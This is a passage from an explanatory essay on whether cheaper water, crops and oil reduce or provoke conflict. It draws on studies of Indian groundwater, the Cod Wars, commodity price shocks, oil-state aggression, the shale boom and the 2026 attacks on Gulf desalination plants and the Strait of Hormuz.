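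Poverty was 9 to 10 percent higher in the villages with deeper water, and disputes over irrigation water were 25 percent more common there. If 40 of every 100 people were poor in the villages with shallower water, about 44 would be poor in those with deeper water. Sekhri gives slightly higher figures in a summary for the Darden School of Business and says the groundwater data came from five districts in Uttar Pradesh.

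The result for disputes comes from a survey of only some of the villages and concerns quarrels over irrigation, not deaths. Later work gives some support to the poverty result. *Way Down in the Hole* (Blakeslee, Fishman and Srinivasan, 2020) found that farm income and wealth fell sharply when wells dried up, and did not recover. *Watering the Seeds of the Rural Economy* (Boudot-Reddy and Butler, 2024) used the same pump limit and found that easier access to groundwater improved farm output but raised household consumption only modestly.

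Sekhri's study is good evidence that cheap water reduces local disputes, as Hassabis would expect. But it also implies that disputes will increase if cheap pumping lowers the water table too far. A village whose water table is 7 metres down and falling 30 centimetres a year will cross the 8-metre limit in a little over three years. Cheaper deep pumps would postpone the problem but not refill the aquifer.

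### The Cod Wars

Better trawlers can deplete a shared stock of fish much as cheaper pumps deplete a shared aquifer. British trawlers began fishing the rich grounds off Iceland around 1890, when a country's waters extended only three miles from shore (Johannesson 2003). By the 1950s, British and West German trawlers were catching as much fish there as Iceland's entire industry, and stocks were declining, according to British Sea Fishing's *The Cod Wars*.

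Iceland responded by claiming more and more of the sea:

| Years of dispute | Limit Iceland claimed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1952–56 | 4 miles | The British fishing industry blocked imports of Icelandic fish |
| 1958–61 | 12 miles | The Royal Navy protected British trawlers |
| 1972–73 | 50 miles | Icelandic patrol boats cut trawlers' nets loose |
| 1975–76 | 200 miles | More net-cutting, and collisions with British frigates |

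Britain and Iceland both belonged to NATO when they clashed in the Cod Wars. In *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?*, Steinsson (2015) tests four theories of why they clashed, including Fearon's. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, the only confirmed death was that of an Icelandic engineer, who died in an accident in 1973 while repairing a patrol boat after a collision.

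Britain accepted Iceland's 200-mile fishing zone in 1976. Iceland's threat to close an important NATO base mattered as much as any principle about fish. The settlement eliminated thousands of jobs in British fishing towns, but it ended the dispute even though cod remained valuable and trawlers kept improving. Countries agreed on 200-mile zones as the international standard in 1982.

The zone put one government in charge of the whole stock. In the example of the ten farmers, a single owner of the aquifer would bear all $0.20 of the damage and leave the extra water in the ground. But Icelandic boats still competed with one another, so Iceland gave each boat a cod quota in 1984. Zones also work less well when the stock moves. Mackerel began entering Icelandic waters in large numbers in the 2000s, and Iceland and its neighbours have argued over shares of the catch ever since.

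### When other technologies reduce pumping

Cheap energy can also provide alternatives to groundwater, such as desalination, recycled sewage and drip irrigation, which delivers water directly to plants through small tubes. But these reduce pumping only if people leave the saved water in the ground.

Even with free energy, desalinated water would cost about twice the $0.12 that extra water is worth to the farmers in the example. If a coastal city switches to desalinated water and shuts down its wells, the aquifer benefits only as long as farmers do not pump the water the city leaves behind. Recycled sewage adds to the supply if it would otherwise have flowed into the sea, but not if it was already soaking back into the aquifer.

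Drip irrigation can make depletion worse. Suppose a farmer floods a field with 10,000 cubic metres of groundwater. The crop uses 6,000, and the other 4,000 seep back into the aquifer. With drip irrigation, the farmer can spread the same 10,000 over 50 percent more land. The crops then use 9,000 and only 1,000 seep back, so the aquifer's net loss rises by 50 percent even though the farmer pumps the same amount.

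In five districts of Rajasthan where drip irrigation and sprinklers are common, farmers reduced their withdrawals between 2013 and 2020 by about 69 million cubic metres a year, NCAP found. But homes and industry increased theirs by 208 million, and the water table kept falling. *Impact Evaluation of a Solar Powered Drip Irrigation Intervention in Eastern Yemen* (Jovanovic, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that gave farmers solar pumps and drip systems together. The farmers switched from cereals to vegetables, but the study did not measure how much water they pumped.

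Canal water has been more promising in Punjab. Down To Earth reports that pumping has eased in areas where canals now bring more water. A farmer with enough canal water has little reason to pump groundwater, even for free. But the canals draw on Punjab's rivers, some of which Haryana also claims, so relieving the aquifer this way could make that dispute harder to settle.

### What a limit has to do

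A technology that makes pumping cheaper can ease disputes over a shared aquifer only if something else keeps total use within what rain and rivers replace. Limiting each well is not enough. For the Sana'a Basin, Aklan and Lackner propose that solar pumps should go no deeper than 200 metres and deliver at most 250 cubic metres a day. The basin had over 13,000 wells in 2011. If each pumped that much, together they would take about 1.2 billion cubic metres a year, but less than 0.8 billion falls on the basin as rain. The government would also have to limit the number of wells or divide a fixed total amount of water among them.

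The limit also has to cover the water that crops use up, because a farmer with drip irrigation can drain an aquifer faster without pumping more. Each user also needs some assurance that the others will comply. In the example, a farmer who secretly pumped an extra 10,000 cubic metres while the others held back would gain $700 a year. At the old energy price the farmer would have lost $100, so cheap energy creates a new need for enforcement.

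A fee of more than $0.07 per cubic metre would remove the temptation. Solar pump operators in Bangladesh charge farmers for water, and CGIAR's *Does solar irrigation threaten groundwater sustainability?* reports no significant rise in groundwater use there. Gujarat's payments for spare electricity work like a fee but don't require metering the water. If energy became almost free, as Hassabis expects, no utility would pay 7 rupees for a kilowatt-hour, and farmers would again have no reason to switch off their pumps. Governments would then have to limit or charge for the water itself.

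Such limits are easier to introduce before farmers have come to depend on cheap pumping. Punjab ended free farm electricity in 2002 and restored it three years later.

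## What swings in oil and crop prices did to war

Changes in world prices give researchers many more tests than inventions do, since few inventions have a cutoff as convenient as the 8-metre limit on Indian pumps. For example, a good harvest in Brazil can make coffee much cheaper, which makes coffee-growing villages in Colombia poorer for reasons unrelated to their own politics. Researchers can then compare violence there with violence in villages that grow other crops.

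### Forty-six natural experiments

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) combined the results of many such tests. The search found 3,346 publications, of which 376 related commodity prices to armed conflict within countries. Only 46 of these were suitable natural experiments, and 37 of the 46 had enough data to put the results on a common scale. Those 37 studies gave 88 estimates, because some covered several commodities or measured conflict in several ways.

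On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, but price changes for different commodities had opposite effects. In this table, −0.021 means that when the price rises by one standard deviation, conflict falls by 0.021 standard deviations.

| Commodity | Estimates | Average effect of a price rise | p-value | Expected effect in other places | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crops | 45 | −0.021 | Below 0.001 | −0.009 | 0.17 |
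| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | 0.001 | +0.010 | 0.001 |
| Minerals dug by hand | 16 | +0.004 | 0.03 | +0.004 | 0.07 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 | 0.90 | +0.003 | 0.40 |
| Several commodities together | 10 | +0.004 | 0.59 | +0.006 | 0.73 |
| All types, weighted equally | 88 | −0.001 | 0.62 | +0.004 | 0.22 |

These effects look tiny, partly because conflict is rare. If 1 percent of districts have fighting in a given year, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. A change of 0.021 standard deviations is 0.2 points, or a fifth of that 1 percent. Blair and colleagues estimate that when coffee prices rose by 190 percent between 1993 and 1998, attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia fell by 55 percent. When oil prices rose by 116 percent between 1998 and 2000, paramilitary attacks in Colombia's oil areas increased by about 16 percent.

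The pattern matches Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, in which growing crops takes many workers and producing oil takes few. Digging gold and diamonds by hand also takes many workers, but armed groups can steal these minerals so easily that higher prices lead to slightly more conflict. Commercial mines have only four estimates, too few to conclude much.

The result for crops may not hold everywhere. The last two columns allow the true effect to differ from place to place, which makes the estimate for crops smaller and no longer statistically significant. The effect varies so much that higher crop prices would increase conflict in about four places out of ten, if the effects follow a bell curve as the method assumes. Some crops also need less labour than others. One of the studies found that higher banana prices increased conflict only where large plantations grew bananas.

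If price falls have the opposite effect of price rises, these results imply that cheaper oil should reduce fighting in oil areas and cheaper crops should increase it in farming areas. Blair and colleagues used a formula that assumes the effects are opposite, so their results can't show that they are.

Janus and Riera-Crichton (2024), in *Asymmetric Effects of Positive and Negative Commodity Price Shocks During Civil Wars*, found that battle deaths in ongoing civil wars increased when the prices of a country's exports fell. Deaths also tended to increase when those prices rose, mainly in fossil fuel exporters with weak institutions. Gazzani, Herrera and Vicondoa (2026), in *The asymmetric effects of commodity price shocks in emerging economies*, found that price falls affect output and investment more abruptly than price rises do. A fall in crop prices could therefore push more people into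 armed groups than an equal rise would keep out.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia had both kinds of price change during the same civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries. The fall in coffee prices is especially relevant to technology because it came from greater supply. Dube and Vargas's *Resource Curse in Reverse* attributes the fall to increased production in Brazil and Vietnam.

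In the final version of their study, published in 2013, Dube and Vargas compared more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Coffee prices fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. This led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks, 22 percent more clashes and 14 percent more deaths in the average coffee municipality than in places that grew no coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas, which supports the idea that farm workers had less to lose by joining an armed group.

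Dube and Vargas used satellite data to check whether planting of coca, the raw material for cocaine, had increased more in the coffee municipalities than elsewhere, and found that it had not. They checked because growers might instead have switched to coca and attracted armed groups that way.

Oil prices rose 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, which led to 14 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality. Local governments there received more oil royalties, and kidnappings of politicians and community leaders increased. A 58 percent fall in the price would undo that rise and, if the effect is symmetrical, reduce attacks by about 12 percent. Coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil, while sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the pattern of coffee.

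### Growers and buyers in Africa

Coffee growers sell nearly all their crop abroad, so its price hardly affects what their neighbours can afford to eat. Food prices affect both growers and buyers. In *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, McGuirk and Burke (2017) separated the effects on growers and buyers by dividing the continent into squares about 55 kilometres wide and recording which crops were grown in each. African wars are unlikely to have caused the price changes, because Africa grows less than 6 percent of the world's cereals, according to IGC's *Food fights*.

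In a revised version of the study, a one-standard-deviation rise in local crop prices reduced battles over territory by about 15 percent in food-growing areas. Where people grew no crops, higher food prices led to more battles, probably because hungry people were more willing to become soldiers. Looting, riots and attacks on civilians increased by 17 percent even in food-growing areas, because many people there buy their food and the farmers' stocks were worth more. In surveys, commercial food farmers also reported more theft and violence after prices rose.

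McGuirk and Burke estimate that the world food price spike of 2004 to 2008 reduced the chance of battles by 13 percent through its effect on growers and increased it by 19 percent through its effect on buyers. The spike led to more fighting overall, though an average for a whole country can miss both effects. If falling prices have the opposite effects, cheaper food should reduce violence across Africa as a whole but increase battles in the places that grow it.

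### Cheap crops and the start of civil wars

The largest wars seemed to be an exception. An influential 2014 study by Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found that price changes had no effect on whether new conflicts began. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) reanalysed their data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and reached a different conclusion because he measured prices differently.

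Researchers usually combine the prices of a country's exports into an index, giving more weight to the larger exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights over time. Suppose a country earns equal amounts from coffee, priced at 200, and cotton, priced at 100. The index is 141. If unrest disrupts the coffee harvest and coffee's weight falls to a quarter, the index drops to 119, though neither price has changed. The early effects of a war would then look like a fall in prices. Bazzi and Blattman used weights from earlier years to limit this problem, but unrest can disrupt exports long before a war begins.

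Using fixed weights, Ciccone estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in crop prices over three years reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30 percent, and by about 60 percent in sub-Saharan Africa since 1980. With changing weights, the estimates were less than half as large and not statistically significant.

Fixed weights isolate the effect of prices better, but the evidence is still limited. The African sample since 1980 contains only about 26 outbreaks of civil war, so a few wars could change the result. When Ciccone used only each country's main crop export, the effect over the full period was no longer significant. The index also covers exports, so it provides little evidence about people who buy imported food.

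### When fighting moves to the oilfields

Dreher, Pan and Herrmann (2026), in *Refineries, Pipelines and Petroleum Fields*, studied where fighting occurs when oil prices change. They used monthly data from low- and middle-income countries between 1989 and 2021 and divided the countries into squares the same size as McGuirk and Burke's. When the oil price rose by one standard deviation, or about 55 percent, deadly conflict became 7.7 percent more likely in squares with oil and less likely in nearby squares without it.

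Oil was cheapest in December 1998 and most expensive in July 2008. Dreher and colleagues estimate that this price rise increased the monthly chance of conflict by 0.51 percentage points in squares with oil, and reduced it by 0.13 points in adjacent squares and 0.18 points in the next ring of squares. Because many more squares are near oil than contain it, the average change across all squares was close to zero. Cheaper oil might therefore move fighting away from oilfields without reducing the total.

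Armed groups seem more attracted to oil in the ground than to working wells. Higher oil prices had a strong effect on conflict around petroleum fields but none at extraction sites, where governments may use their higher revenue to pay for guards. In a second database, which includes smaller clashes, battles around petroleum fields instead became slightly rarer when oil prices rose. Protests increased near pipelines and refineries, and in the grid squares around the oil areas. The study compares places within the same country and month, so it would miss any change in violence that affected a whole country equally, such as one caused by cuts to an oil exporter's budget.

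### Oil as a weapon between states

All of these studies concern conflicts within countries. Oil has also affected disputes between states, but there are too few of those for the same methods to work well.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had occupied some of their territory since 1967. Arab oil producers then cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and other supporters of Israel. The embargo did not hurt its targets much more than other countries, because oil companies rerouted supplies from elsewhere. The production cuts, which removed about 7.5 percent of world supply, mattered more. The official price rose from about $3 a barrel to $11.65 by January. If the cuts alone explained the increase, the demand elasticity was only about 0.06, within the range that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

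The 1973 oil embargo was a fight over Israel in which oil was the weapon. The producers had leverage because buyers had no quick substitute. They lifted the embargo in March 1974, although Israel still held most of the land it had captured in 1967. British documents released thirty years later show that Britain's intelligence chiefs thought the United States might seize oilfields in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi if the embargo dragged on. The United States did not invade, but Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that a buyer would be tempted to invade when supply is scarce and demand is inelastic.

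Because oil was expensive, power stations switched to coal and nuclear energy, cars used less fuel, and companies drilled in Alaska and the North Sea. Saudi Arabia cut its output by about three-quarters to support the price, then gave up in late 1985. By mid-1986 oil had fallen from almost $30 a barrel to around $10.

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, when oil prices were near their peak. The price collapse of 1986 roughly halved Iran's oil income, but attacks on ships in the Gulf more than doubled that year, and the war lasted another two years. Oil still funded both armies at the lower price, so each side had reason to attack the other's exports.

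Algeria depended almost entirely on oil and gas for its export income, so when oil prices fell, the government cut spending and imports. Riots broke out in 1988, and the army killed hundreds of people. The government then allowed competitive elections, but the army cancelled them in 1992 when an Islamist party was about to win, and the civil war that followed killed more than 100,000 people. Cheap oil helped cause the crisis, but the army's decision was a more direct cause of the war.

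### Why Iraq invaded Kuwait

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 is the best-known case of a government complaining about cheap oil and then starting a war. Iraq owed roughly $80 billion after fighting Iran, some of it to Kuwait. The price of oil fell from about $20 a barrel in January 1990 to about $14 in June, while Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates pumped more than they had agreed to in OPEC, the oil exporters' group. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, called this a kind of war against his country and said that each $1 drop in the price of a barrel cost Iraq $1 billion a year. His figure was right, because Iraq exported about 2.8 million barrels a day, or 1 billion a year.

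Money was one motive for taking Kuwait. Its output of about 2 million barrels a day was worth roughly $10 billion a year at $14 a barrel, compared with almost $15 billion at $20, so the fall in price had made Kuwait a smaller prize. But Iraq's own oil income had fallen by the same proportion, while its debts had not. Taking Kuwait would also let Iraq cancel a debt and stop a competitor from pushing down the price of Iraqi oil. The contest model leaves out this incentive to raise the price because it treats the value of the prize as fixed.

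Iraq's demand for higher oil prices does not explain the invasion on its own. In late July, OPEC raised its target price to $21, and Kuwait agreed to respect its quota. Iraq had asked for $25, so it got much of what it wanted on price, yet it invaded within a week. It also wanted debt relief, more money and access to two Kuwaiti islands. In *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), the political scientist Emily Meierding argues that Hussein's main motive was fear. He believed the United States was trying to weaken his government and that the low oil price was part of the plan.

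Iraq had the means to invade Kuwait because it had built an army of about a million men with earlier oil revenue and loans from Gulf states, including Kuwait, whose own forces numbered about 20,000. The collapse in oil prices reduced Iraq's income much faster than its military strength. That made 1990 dangerous, because Iraq could still win easily but could not afford to keep such an army for long.

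Iraq also used older complaints as a pretext for the invasion. It accused Kuwait of stealing oil from the Rumaila field, which crosses the border, and claimed that Kuwait was historically part of Iraq. The territorial claim did not depend on cheap oil, since an earlier Iraqi government had made it in 1961, when Kuwait became independent, and had backed down after Britain sent troops.

Other oil exporters, including Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela, lost income in 1990 without invading a neighbour. Cheap oil probably made Iraq's invasion of Kuwait more likely, but only because Iraq also had large debts, a powerful army and a weak neighbour with oil.

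### Aggressive oil states

*Petro-Aggression* (2013), by the political scientist Jeff Colgan, offers a more general explanation of why some oil exporters start wars. It defines a petrostate as a country that gets at least a tenth of its national income from oil exports. Since the 1970s, petrostates have got into military disputes about 50 percent more often than other countries. The difference comes mainly from petrostates with revolutionary governments, such as Iraq under Hussein, Iran after 1979 and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi.

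Colgan argues that revolutions tend to bring risk-takers to power, and that oil income lets them take more risks. A leader who can pay supporters and police from oil revenue is more likely to survive a failed war. Gaddafi, for instance, stayed in power for more than twenty years after losing a long war in Chad. In a petrostate without a revolutionary leader, oil can make the government more cautious because it has more to lose from disrupting its exports.

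Before about 1970, petrostates got into no more disputes than other countries. Oil was cheap then, and foreign companies kept much of the profit. This suggests that oil income matters more than having oil. But several new governments also came to power in the Middle East around 1970, and Colgan's revolutionary petrostates are few and mostly in one region.

In 2014, the political scientist Cullen Hendrix found that oil exporters got into significantly more disputes than other countries when oil cost more than about $77 a barrel in 2008 dollars. This supports the hope that cheap energy would make such states less aggressive. Iraq was an exception, since it invaded Kuwait soon after oil had sold for the equivalent of about $23.

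### Shale drilling and the price collapse of 2014

Shale drilling let American companies produce oil from rock that had been too dense to be worth tapping. A crew drills down two or three kilometres, then sideways through the layer of rock, and pumps in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. The water cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so oil can flow out.

US crude output rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 8.8 million in 2014 and more than 12 million in 2019. Higher output and more efficient cars helped cut net imports from about 60 percent of the oil the country used in 2005 to 24 percent in 2015. In 2020 the United States exported more petroleum than it imported, for the first full year since at least 1949.

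The price of oil fell from about $112 a barrel in June 2014 to less than $30 in January 2016. Shale oil was only part of the reason. The economist Lutz Kilian estimated that oil would have cost about $10 a barrel more in mid-2014 without shale oil. Kilian and Christiane Baumeister found that more than half of the fall in the second half of 2014 was predictable from changes in supply and demand before July, and that a weaker world economy explained much of the rest. OPEC also chose in November 2014 not to cut production.

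Exporters did not become uniformly more peaceful or more violent:

| Country | What happened | Other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela | The economy collapsed, more than 100 people died during protests in 2017, and millions emigrated | Years of mismanagement, and later US sanctions |
| Nigeria | Militants bombed pipelines in 2016 and cut oil output by about a third | The government was prosecuting a former militant leader |
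| Russia | It kept supporting the war in eastern Ukraine and entered Syria's civil war in 2015 | It had seized Crimea when oil was above $100 |
| Saudi Arabia | It began bombing Yemen in March 2015 | Rebels had taken Yemen's capital, and Saudi Arabia had large savings |

Since 2009, Nigeria had paid former militants to stop attacking the oil industry. When revenue fell, the government cut the budget for these payments by about 70 percent, and new attacks soon followed. Stolen oil was worth less than before, but the government could no longer afford to pay the militants as much.

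Shale also made it easier for importing countries to put economic pressure on exporters. Iran's oil exports fell by more than a million barrels a day after the United States and Europe tightened sanctions in 2012. President Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon, said that higher production in the United States and elsewhere had made this possible without a great burden on other countries. The sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, so more plentiful oil helped settle one dispute for a while. It did not end American involvement in the region, as the Gulf war of 2026 showed.

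The low prices did not last either. Output from a shale well drops steeply in its first year, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production. They shut down about four-fifths of their US oil rigs between late 2014 and mid-2016. At the end of 2016, OPEC and Russia agreed to cut output, and oil was back above $70 a barrel in 2018.

### If the fall in price is permanent

A technology could permanently lower a resource's price, which would change the incentives that price studies measure. Suppose a field earns $1,000 a year. At 5 percent interest, it is worth $20,000. A farmer who leaves it for a year to help seize a neighbour's field gives up $1,000 for a chance at land worth $20,000.

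| Crop price | Income given up | Value of the neighbour's field | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | $1,000 | $20,000 | 20 |
| Halved for one year | $500 | About $19,500 | 39 |
| Halved permanently | $500 | $10,000 | 20 |

A year of low crop prices makes fighting much more attractive because the farmer's income falls while the land keeps most of its value. A permanent price fall reduces both equally. Fighting also uses up lives and weapons, which don't lose value when the crop does, so a permanent fall could make war less attractive than before. In McGuirk and Burke's model, likewise, a price fall leads to more battles over land only if it is temporary enough. Prices tended to return towards normal for 9 of the 11 crops they tested.

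The price studies also tend to cover people whose product became cheaper while their methods stayed the same. Colombia's coffee growers were in much the same position as Green Revolution farmers without irrigation, who had no extra grain to sell when the price fell. The warning from Colombia therefore applies most to people who must compete with a new technology they can't use.

If fusion or solar power permanently replaced most oil, governments that depend on oil revenue would face a problem similar to the one they had after 2014, but for much longer. Saudi Arabia drew down more than $200 billion of its foreign reserves in the three years after 2014 while it waited for prices to recover. If demand for oil never recovered, savings could only delay the spending cuts.

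## How cheaper supply creates new dependence

Once a technology ends a shortage, people build their lives around the new supply, and losing it can hurt them more than the old shortage did. Kuwait has only 4 cubic metres of renewable fresh water per person a year, about as much as a German uses in a month. Kuwait City could not exist at its present size without desalination. The six Gulf monarchies quadrupled their output of desalinated water between 1990 and 2022, and CSIS's *Could Iran Disrupt the Gulf Countries’ Desalinated Water Supplies?*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, shows how much they now rely on it:

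| Country | Share of drinking water from desalination | Share of all water demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qatar | 99% | 77% |
| Bahrain | Over 90% | 68% |
| Kuwait | 90% | 42% |
| Oman | 86% | 31% |
| Saudi Arabia | 70% | 18% |
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | 52% |

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and within days missiles and drones were damaging these desalination plants. Water was a target in the war but did not cause it. Before the fighting, the United States had been negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme (Gambrell and Ezzidin, 2026, *Desalination plants, a vital source of Mideast drinking water, come under attack*).

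In the contest model, a resource is worth what the winner could earn from it, so the model can't explain why anyone would attack a water plant. In August Kuwait ordered a $372 million plant that will make 60 million imperial gallons (273,000 cubic metres) a day, according to MEED's *Wabag confirms $372m Kuwait desalination contract* (2026). At Hassyan's price, a day's output would sell for about $100,000. But an attacker who destroys a plant wants leverage, which depends on the harm to the people who lose the water. If emergency water delivered by truck cost $5 per cubic metre, replacing the plant's output would cost almost $1.4 million a day. Cheaper desalination lowers the price the water would sell for but not the cost of replacing it by truck.

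Weinberg's reserve plant for Israel would have backed up a river. Kuwait has no river to fall back on if it loses its plants.

### The attacks on water plants

The first damage may have been accidental. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Fujairah F1 complex in the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait's Doha West plant seemed to have been damaged by attacks on nearby ports or by debris from intercepted drones, but both kept running.

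On 7 March Iran accused the United States of striking a desalination plant on Qeshm Island, in the Strait of Hormuz, and disrupting the water supply of 30 villages. US Central Command denied hitting any Iranian desalination plant, according to To Vima. The next day Bahrain accused Iran of damaging one of its desalination plants with a drone, but reported no effect on supply. Think Global Health counts 103 such plants in Bahrain, which helps to explain why damage to one had so little effect.

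Kuwait came under attack more often. On 30 March a strike caused "significant material damage" to a service building at a power and water plant, and Argus Media reported another attack on such facilities later that week. Kuwait blamed Iran. Israel was also accused, but its military said it was unaware of the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kuwait says Iran damaged a desalination plant in another attack*. Iranian drones then damaged two Kuwaiti plants in one day, according to *Kuwait’s power, water plants damaged as Iran keeps attacking Gulf states*.

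The United States and Iran agreed in June to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed in July, and the attacks on Kuwait resumed:

- On 17 July, Iranian strikes started a fire at a power and water plant and damaged a large number of its generating units, according to Hammerschlag (2026), in *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant*.
- On 18 July, another strike caused a fire at a desalination plant and forced several generating units offline.
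- On 20 July, attackers hit several power and water plants. It was the fourth day of such attacks in a row, Arab Times' *Iranian Attacks Hit Kuwait Power and Desalination Plants for Fourth Straight Day* (2026) reported.

Iranian state television also said that American air strikes had hit a power and desalination plant at Bonji, a village on the strait. Iran's energy minister called an American attack on a desalination plant in the Jask region a war crime, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran condemns US attack on desalination plant as war crime* (2026). The two reports may concern the same plant.

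Kuwaiti officials said the July attacks caused fires and the loss of generating units, but did not report a loss of water. The electricity ministry urged people to ration power, according to *Kuwait says power and water desalination plant targeted in Iranian attack* (L'Orient Today, 2026). *Kuwaitis ration electricity as Iran hits power grid* (Salem, 2026) reported that residents of one of the world's hottest countries cut their air conditioning at the height of summer. The attacks therefore caused hardship, but much less than losing the capital's drinking water would have.

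By early December the heaviest fighting had subsided, though the United States and Iran were still exchanging occasional strikes. Iran was concentrating on ships. An analyst in Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026) explains that attacks on single tankers raise the pressure without risking a much wider war, as strikes on energy infrastructure would. Iran warned again that month that it would attack infrastructure in the region if its own was attacked, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026).

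### Why power and water fail together

About three-quarters of the Gulf monarchies' desalination plants are joined to power stations, which saves money. Older plants boil seawater with steam that has already passed through the power station's turbines, and newer ones run their pumps on the station's electricity. A plant and its power station can also share a seawater intake. But a missile that hits the boilers, generators or intake can stop the water supply as well as the power, even if it leaves the desalination equipment intact.

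Reverse osmosis made desalination cheap but also more sensitive to dirty seawater. Oil or algae can clog the membranes, whereas the older boiling process is less affected. In 2008 and 2009, a huge algal bloom shut several plants in Oman and the Emirates for up to two months. An oil spill could do the same to every plant along a stretch of coast.

In 1991, Iraqi forces attacked Kuwait's water supply both by destroying most of the country's desalination capacity and by releasing millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf. After the war, Kuwaiti households had running water only four days a week, and ships and hundreds of trucks brought in more water.

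Repairs can take weeks, but the Gulf states store little water. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have too little storage to cover a serious interruption, according to CSIS. The Emirates plan to store enough water for two days of normal demand, which officials expect to last 16 to 45 days under emergency rationing.

Rationing on that scale would be severe. People in the Gulf each use close to 550 litres of water a day, compared with about 120 in Germany, according to Arab News' *The Gulf’s race for water security* (2026). Two days' supply at the Gulf rate would last nine days at the German rate. Each person would have 69 litres a day if it had to last 16 days, and 24 litres if it had to last 45.

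Oil is much easier to store than water. Japan had more than 200 days of oil in reserve before the war. At $75 a barrel, a cubic metre of crude is worth about $470, over a thousand times as much as a cubic metre of desalinated water, but a tank for it does not cost a thousand times as much. Stockpiles of oil therefore tend to last much longer than stockpiles of water, although people can survive much longer without oil.

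### The closing of the Strait of Hormuz

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's crude oil and a similar share of its traded natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Iran effectively closed the strait after the first attacks. According to the International Energy Agency's *Oil Market Report* (May 2026), the Gulf countries that depend on the strait were producing 14.4 million barrels a day less by April than before. North Sea crude averaged about $120 a barrel that month and at one point reached $144, compared with roughly $74 before the war.

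The price had to rise a lot because people find it hard to cut their oil use quickly. World demand in the second quarter was about 4.7 percent lower than a year earlier, based on the IEA's August report. Combined with April's price, that drop implies a demand elasticity of about 0.1, at the top of the short-run range that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. The estimate is rough because some buyers cut back when they could not get fuel at any price.

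Countries limited the rise by drawing 250 million barrels from storage in March and April. Producers elsewhere also exported more, and the market had a surplus when the war began.

The June agreement was supposed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and lift an American blockade of Iranian ports (Asharq Al-Awsat, *IEA Sees Gradual Hormuz Recovery Tipping Into Significant 2027 Surplus*, 2026). World supply rose by 4.1 million barrels a day that month, but renewed fighting then disrupted tanker traffic again (Oil & Gas Journal, *IEA*, 2026). Only eight ships crossed on 16 July, and the count fell to seven in August (Gnana, *Strait of Hormuz traffic drops to seven ships*, 2026). The IEA estimated in August that 8.3 million barrels a day of Gulf output had still been shut in during July.

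Oil exports have since recovered much further than overall shipping. In mid-November, traffic through the strait was about 65 percent below its prewar level, according to *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026). Yet the Gulf exported about 13 million barrels of crude a day that month, about 80 percent of the prewar amount. About two-thirds of this oil left through the strait, in tankers that crossed at night under American protection with their location signals switched off. The rest went by pipeline to ports outside the strait. On 2 December, Brent, the main international crude, cost $96.30 a barrel, roughly 30 percent more than before the war.

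Diesel remained much scarcer than crude. In November it cost nearly $180 a barrel in Europe, 77 percent more than before the war, because Gulf exports of refined fuels and bottled gas were still at about half their earlier level. Natural gas is also harder to reroute than crude. Qatar liquefies its gas and ships it through the strait, and it has no pipeline to carry the gas around it. When those cargoes stop, importers in Europe and Asia have to bid against one another for gas from elsewhere, which raises the price for all of them.

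Control of the strait became one of the main issues in the war, although the war began for other reasons. Iran wants sole control and fees from passing ships, while the United States treats the strait as an international waterway.

Iran has suffered from the same dependence. The American blockade stopped its exports, and by December Iran had sold the 136 million barrels it held outside the region when the war began. Its oil revenue could fall to zero by the middle of the month.

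### What American oil changed

The shale boom made the United States roughly self-sufficient in oil, but it did not protect American drivers from the war's effect on prices. American producers can sell abroad, so a refinery in Texas has to pay nearly as much as one in Korea. On 2 December the main American crude cost $87.70 a barrel, only $8.60 less than Brent.

Self-sufficiency changed who receives the extra money when oil prices rise. Americans use about 20 million barrels a day, so a rise of $30 a barrel costs them about $600 million a day. When imports and exports are close to balance, most of that goes to American companies and their shareholders. In 2005, when net imports were about 12.5 million barrels a day, the same rise would have sent $375 million a day abroad. The country as a whole now loses much less from expensive oil, but a truck driver who owns no oil shares is no better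 off.

American producers also helped replace the missing oil. Crude exports from countries around the Atlantic rose by 3.5 million barrels a day between February and May, with notable gains from the United States. But although the United States produced all its own oil, its government still cared about the world price. Its war therefore led it to ease pressure on Russia, another adversary, by temporarily waiving sanctions on Russian oil already at sea.

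Self-sufficiency in oil did not keep American forces out of the Gulf either. By mid-July, 14 American service members had died, and the navy has since protected tankers that mostly supply Asia. Having its own oil may have made the United States more willing to start the war, because it had less to lose if the strait closed. The nuclear dispute would have existed anyway.

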